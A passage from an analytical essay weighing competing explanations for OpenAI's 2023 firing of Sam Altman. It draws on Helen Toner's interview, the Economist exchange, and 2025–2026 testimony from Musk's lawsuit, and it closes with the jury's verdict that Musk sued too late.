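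This claim also blurs the line between the two explanations more than any other. Toner was accusing Altman of misinforming the board, so it belongs to the candour explanation. But the directors would probably have cared less if the inaccurate information had been about something unrelated to safety, such as office leases. Their job was to make sure that the mission came first, and they could not do that if they had the wrong idea of how OpenAI checked its models.

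Toner also cited Altman's effort to remove her from the board over her paper. She thought the press had overplayed this episode, because the directors were already talking seriously about firing him by then. She gave more weight to a series of conversations with the directors, mostly in October 2023, in which two executives said they could not trust Altman and that he was the wrong person to lead OpenAI to artificial general intelligence. They used the phrase "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots and other documents. Toner said they had since tried to play down what they had told the board.

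She did not name them, but The New York Times had already reported that Murati and Sutskever had raised concerns with the board. Murati's lawyer said it was "flat wrong" that she had approached the directors to get Altman fired, and Murati said she had only given feedback when they asked for it. Sutskever's lawyer called the claim that he had approached the board "categorically false". Given the 52-page memo, this denial can only be true if the directors approached him first.

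Toner's account also helps explain the rushed process that WilmerHale criticized. She said the directors had discussed the matter intensively for several weeks but told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they were sure Altman would do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. This is a decent reason for not warning him or Microsoft, but it doesn't explain why, after weeks of preparation, the directors had nothing more to tell 770 employees on the day.

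Toner thought the employees' support for Altman was weaker than it looked. She said staff heard early on that the company would be destroyed unless he returned immediately with a board of his choosing. She also cited the share sale, employees' loyalty to their teams, and some employees' fear that he would retaliate if they opposed him and he came back anyway.

Toner made at least one mistake, saying that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman ran before OpenAI, had fired him. Paul Graham, its co-founder, replied that Y Combinator had asked Altman to choose between the two jobs and would have been happy for him to stay. Graham had already told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that "fired" was the wrong word. This was a bad error to make in an interview about Altman's inaccuracy. Toner also repeated a Wall Street Journal report that senior employees at Loopt, Altman's first company,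 had twice asked its board to fire him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior". That report relied on anonymous sources describing events more than a decade old. Neither story does much to explain what happened in November 2023.

### The exchange in The Economist

Two days before the interview appeared, Toner and McCauley (2024) argued in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* that governments would have to regulate AI companies. They had joined OpenAI's board hoping that its structure could be a model for responsible AI development, but their experience there led them to believe that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

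This conflict between money and the mission sounds like the safety explanation, but the article was about whether a board like theirs could hold a company to its purpose. The five days in November were evidence on that question whatever the directors' reason for firing Altman, because they had used the power the structure gave them, and investors and employees with a great deal of money at stake had helped to reverse the decision.

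Toner and McCauley also complained that OpenAI had "relayed few specifics" to justify the review's conclusion and had not shown the investigation report to employees, the press or the public. The evaluation notes the irony that their own board had faced the same criticism.

Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that they did not accept the two women's claims about events at OpenAI. They wrote that WilmerHale had interviewed both women and that the committee had carefully considered their "ample input". They also wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman, and quoted its list of things that had not caused the firing. Taylor had sent a similar answer to The TED AI Show, which was read out at the end of Toner's interview. In it, he added that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return.

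The WilmerHale finding that Taylor and Summers quoted is a strong reply to the safety explanation, but it mostly fails to answer Toner. She had accused Altman of misleading the board, and the finding covers statements to investors, customers and business partners, not to directors. The next sentence of WilmerHale's findings attributes the firing to a loss of trust between the board and Altman, which is what Toner said had happened.

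A better argument for Taylor and Summers is that WilmerHale would have said Altman had to go if it had found that he repeatedly lied to his board. The firm heard Toner's evidence, read far more documents than the public has seen, and still found that his conduct did not mandate removal. But a board with broad discretion can keep a chief executive who has lied to it, and WilmerHale may have meant only that no legal duty required the directors to fire him. The finding is some evidence that the lawyers did not think the case against Altman was overwhelming, but we can't tell from it which of Toner's examples they believed.

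Taylor and Summers also wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact with the company. They had seen enough of him for this to be a reason to think that he could work honestly with a board. But the previous board had already fired him over his candour, and lawyers were investigating him for part of those six months, so he had unusually strong reasons to keep his new directors informed. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, was not sure that their reply was written in good faith. A simpler criticism is that they answered a different question from the one Toner had raised. Altman himself said in an interview on 29 May that he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with her recollection of events.

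## What witnesses said under oath, 2025 and 2026

Most of the sworn testimony about the firing comes from a lawsuit Elon Musk filed in 2024. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft for turning the charity he had helped to fund into a business. Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, reports that Musk had donated $38 million. He wanted the defendants to pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, and Altman and Brockman to be removed from their jobs.

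Musk was not suing over the firing, but a magistrate judge ruled that it was relevant. If the directors had been unable to control Altman, that supported Musk's claim that the charity no longer governed the business. Musk's lawyers also used the firing to attack Altman's credibility as a witness, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes. OpenAI wanted the jury to see Musk, who owns the rival company xAI, as a jealous competitor. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its counterclaims that he "could not tolerate seeing such success for an enterprise he had abandoned".

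These interests affected which questions the witnesses had to answer. Musk's side gained from every answer about dishonesty. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, said that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial when a lawyer asked what the AI researcher Stuart Russell could discuss. The testimony may therefore make the candour explanation look somewhat stronger than it is. But OpenAI's lawyers had good reason to bring out any ideological motive. They asked Sutskever about Toner's links to Open Philanthropy and to people connected with Anthropic, but spent more time on how little he had checked.

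### Sutskever's memo

Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever on 1 October 2025. He said he had been discussing Altman with the three independent directors, and that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked if he had screenshots. He wrote the 52-page memo in response. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. He told the lawyer he had thought "termination" was the appropriate action.

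He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman, which his lawyers had not given to Musk's side.

Reuters reported from the trial in May 2026 that Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board. That goes further than his deposition, in which he said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had collected the screenshots when the directors asked for them. He said he waited because removal was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession. Their departures partly explain why the board acted in late 2023, after years of internal divisions at OpenAI, because Sutskever had previously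 lacked the votes to remove Altman.

The testimony also undermines the earlier denial by Sutskever's lawyer that Sutskever had approached the board. Toner testified that one starting point for the decision was when Sutskever reached out to confide his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The directors asked for the document, but Sutskever seems to have begun the conversation.

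The memo was a much weaker investigation than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, went through it section by section and asked Sutskever whom he had spoken to. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, about a conversation between Kwon and Altman, or to Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman that he described. Asked why not, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain other employees, but he did not recall discussing this with the directors.

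Sutskever also claimed in his memo that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Toner made much the same claim in her 2024 interview, and Paul Graham disputed it. She may have had other sources, but the memo shows how an unchecked story could reach the directors and look like evidence.

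"Lying" was also a strong word for some of what Sutskever described. When Eddy asked what the lie had been in the episode involving Jakub Pachocki, the researcher Altman had promoted, Sutskever said that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. In another section, he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's demands for more power. Both habits make a chief executive hard to work for. Telling people conflicting things could involve deceit, but leaving Amodei's demands unanswered sounds more like avoiding an argument.

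Sutskever conceded that the process before the firing was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". But he did not withdraw the memo's main charge, and at the trial he confirmed that Altman had undermined executives and pitted them against one another. He said he had signed the letter supporting Altman's return to try to save the company from destruction, so his signature does not show that he had changed his mind about Altman.

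Sutskever also had a financial reason to soften his criticism of OpenAI. He still held a stake in the company, its value had risen since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. But he also runs a competing company, Safe Superintelligence, so his interests were mixed.

### Murati and the directors

Murati also testified, which weakens the objection that Sutskever relied on her. Jurors watched her recorded deposition on 6 May 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, reports that a lawyer asked whether, by the autumn of 2023, she had thought Altman was candid with her. "Not always," she said. She answered "yes" when asked whether he had undermined her and whether he had pitted executives against each other. On these points, Murati, who had supplied the screenshots, confirmed under oath what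 Sutskever had written.

She complained that Altman would say one thing to one person and something completely different to another. She said he had trouble making big, controversial decisions and tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. Slashdot quotes her as saying that her concern was "about Sam creating chaos", not about safety. She called her criticism "completely management related".

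This is a serious problem for the safety explanation, because Murati supplied much of the directors' evidence. But she had no vote, and a director could have read the same screenshots and had different concerns.

Murati also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times. She supported his return because OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Her account is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's testimony that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Toner said Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" after the firing. She said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati also seemed uninterested, Toner said, in telling her own team how much her conversations with the board had mattered to the decision.

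Murati may have wanted the board to restrain Altman and been dismayed when it fired him, or she may have changed her mind when she saw the staff's reaction. Either way, she and Sutskever backed his return because they feared for the company, and both later repeated their complaints about him under oath. Their signatures on the employees' letter are therefore poor evidence that they had come to trust him.

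The directors' testimony is the most direct evidence of why they voted as they did. Toner said there was "no one single cause". She described a "pattern of behavior" related to Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to board oversight. She also cited his "manipulation of board processes" and concerns that two members of his inner management team had raised. Her reasons were close to those she had given in 2024, but this time she was under oath.

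McCauley described "buckets of concerns", which The Mendocino Voice (2026) lists as resistance to oversight, lies, and the worries of OpenAI's senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She said Altman's behaviour had led to "repeated crisis events", and the directors were hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied his dishonesty. OpenAI's structure, which she had liked when she joined in 2018, could work only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, she said.

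She then came closer than the other witnesses to the safety explanation. She testified to growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board was really overseeing the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

McCauley seems to have worried that the directors would soon have to make more important decisions while relying on the word of someone they did not believe. That makes safety a real part of her reasons, though she wasn't saying that OpenAI should slow down or that a particular product was dangerous. Her worry may also help explain why she was unwilling to put up with Altman's conduct for another year.

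Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that the company had become more focused on commercial products during her years there. She also said she worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return had less experience of safety. Her testimony supports the view that OpenAI was changing in the way its cautious employees feared, but she was not a director and could not say whether that was why the board fired Altman.

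### Altman and Nadella

Altman testified on 12 May. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman answered, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). When asked whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been times in his life when he did not, and when asked whether people he had done business with had called him a liar, he said, "I have heard people say that." He disagreed with the witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

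These are sensible answers from a man under hostile questioning, but they are too general to help with any one accusation.

Molo had more success on the subject of Altman's financial interest in OpenAI. Altman confirmed that he held an indirect interest through Y Combinator, and Molo suggested that he had therefore misled the Senate in 2023, when he testified that he had no equity. Altman's lawyers complained in a brief of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew. Holding an interest through an investor is different from owning shares directly, and Altman might not have thought of it as equity. But it is relevant to Toner's complaint that he had presented himself to the board as having no financial interest.

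Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who testified the day before Altman, said he could not get clear answers from the directors about why they had fired Altman. The American Bazaar reported that he supposed there had been "some jealousies or communications" and called the affair "amateur city".

Nadella was guessing about the jealousies, but he knew at first hand that the directors would not explain themselves even to OpenAI's largest backer. This fits Sutskever's description of an inexperienced board. Nadella also had a great deal at stake. Atkins (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, reports that Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement but acknowledged offering to pay up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft.

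### GPT-4 Turbo and the Deployment Safety Board

One accusation concerned both honesty and safety. In 2023 OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, which Altman announced at the developer conference that November. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need a Deployment Safety Board review before release.

Murati checked with Kwon. *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025), by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, had already reported that Kwon, the company's top lawyer, told her he had not said this. When a lawyer asked Murati in the deposition whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No."

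Sutskever's memo included Murati's screenshots of the episode under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". When Eddy asked whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), Sutskever said he did not know. He also did not know whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. "But back then, I thought I knew it," he said.

Murati's sworn testimony is good evidence that Altman told her something untrue about the legal advice. The evidence that he knew it was untrue is weaker, because he could have misunderstood Kwon or remembered a vague conversation in the way that suited him. Neither Murati's answer nor Sutskever's memo shows that OpenAI released the model without a review.

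The difference matters for the opinion of David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert on nonprofit governance. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. He also said it was unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information.

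Musk's lawyers had hired Schizer at $1,500 an hour, and he estimated they had paid him $300,000 to $375,000 so far. His reasoning is still sound, because a board that relies on a review process needs to know when someone goes around it, and a harmless result in one case doesn't mean the process will work in the next. But he was judging the facts Molo gave him, and Sutskever could not confirm the most serious of them.

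This episode also differs from the board's public accusation that Altman lacked candour with *the board*, because here he was talking to Murati. The directors could still reasonably take it as a sign of how he treated people who were supposed to check him.

Hagey reported that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. At about the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Hagey wrote that neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned the test during a long board meeting, and that the independent directors learned of it afterwards from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway.

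This is journalism rather than testimony, but it adds some detail to Toner's 2024 claim that Altman had repeatedly misinformed the board about safety processes. The case of the three enhancements is easier to judge than most of the others because the safety board either approved them or didn't. Altman may have made an honest mistake, but the directors would still have learned that they could not take his word for whether a safety review had happened.

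These cases are hard to assign to only one of the two explanations. A director with no interest in AI risk would probably not have asked for proof of the approvals or cared much about the answer. In that sense, concern about safety was part of why the directors lost confidence in Altman. But if Toner had merely thought the enhancements were unsafe, the board could have told Altman to hold them back and kept him in his job. That remedy would have worked only if the directors could believe him when he said he had done so.

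The cases count against a stronger version of the safety explanation, in which the directors fired Altman to slow OpenAI down. None of the directors complained in this testimony that he had released a model too early. The cases also count, a little less clearly, against the view that the firing was an ordinary quarrel about management. That view fits Murati's account well, but it doesn't explain why Toner was checking safety approvals or why McCauley was thinking about what the board would face next.

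### The verdict

OpenAI had argued throughout that Musk sued too late. To win on that defence, it had to show that any harm to him happened before certain dates, which The American Bazaar gives as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021 for the three counts. On 18 May 2026 the jury agreed with OpenAI after a short deliberation. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

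Even the latest of those dates was more than a year before the board fired Altman. The jurors had heard days of testimony about his character, but The Decoder (2026) reports that they answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form and never reached Musk's allegations. They made no finding on whether Altman was honest with his directors.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and wrote, "The only question is WHEN they did it!" The courts could resolve an appeal on that question without deciding whether Altman had misled the board.
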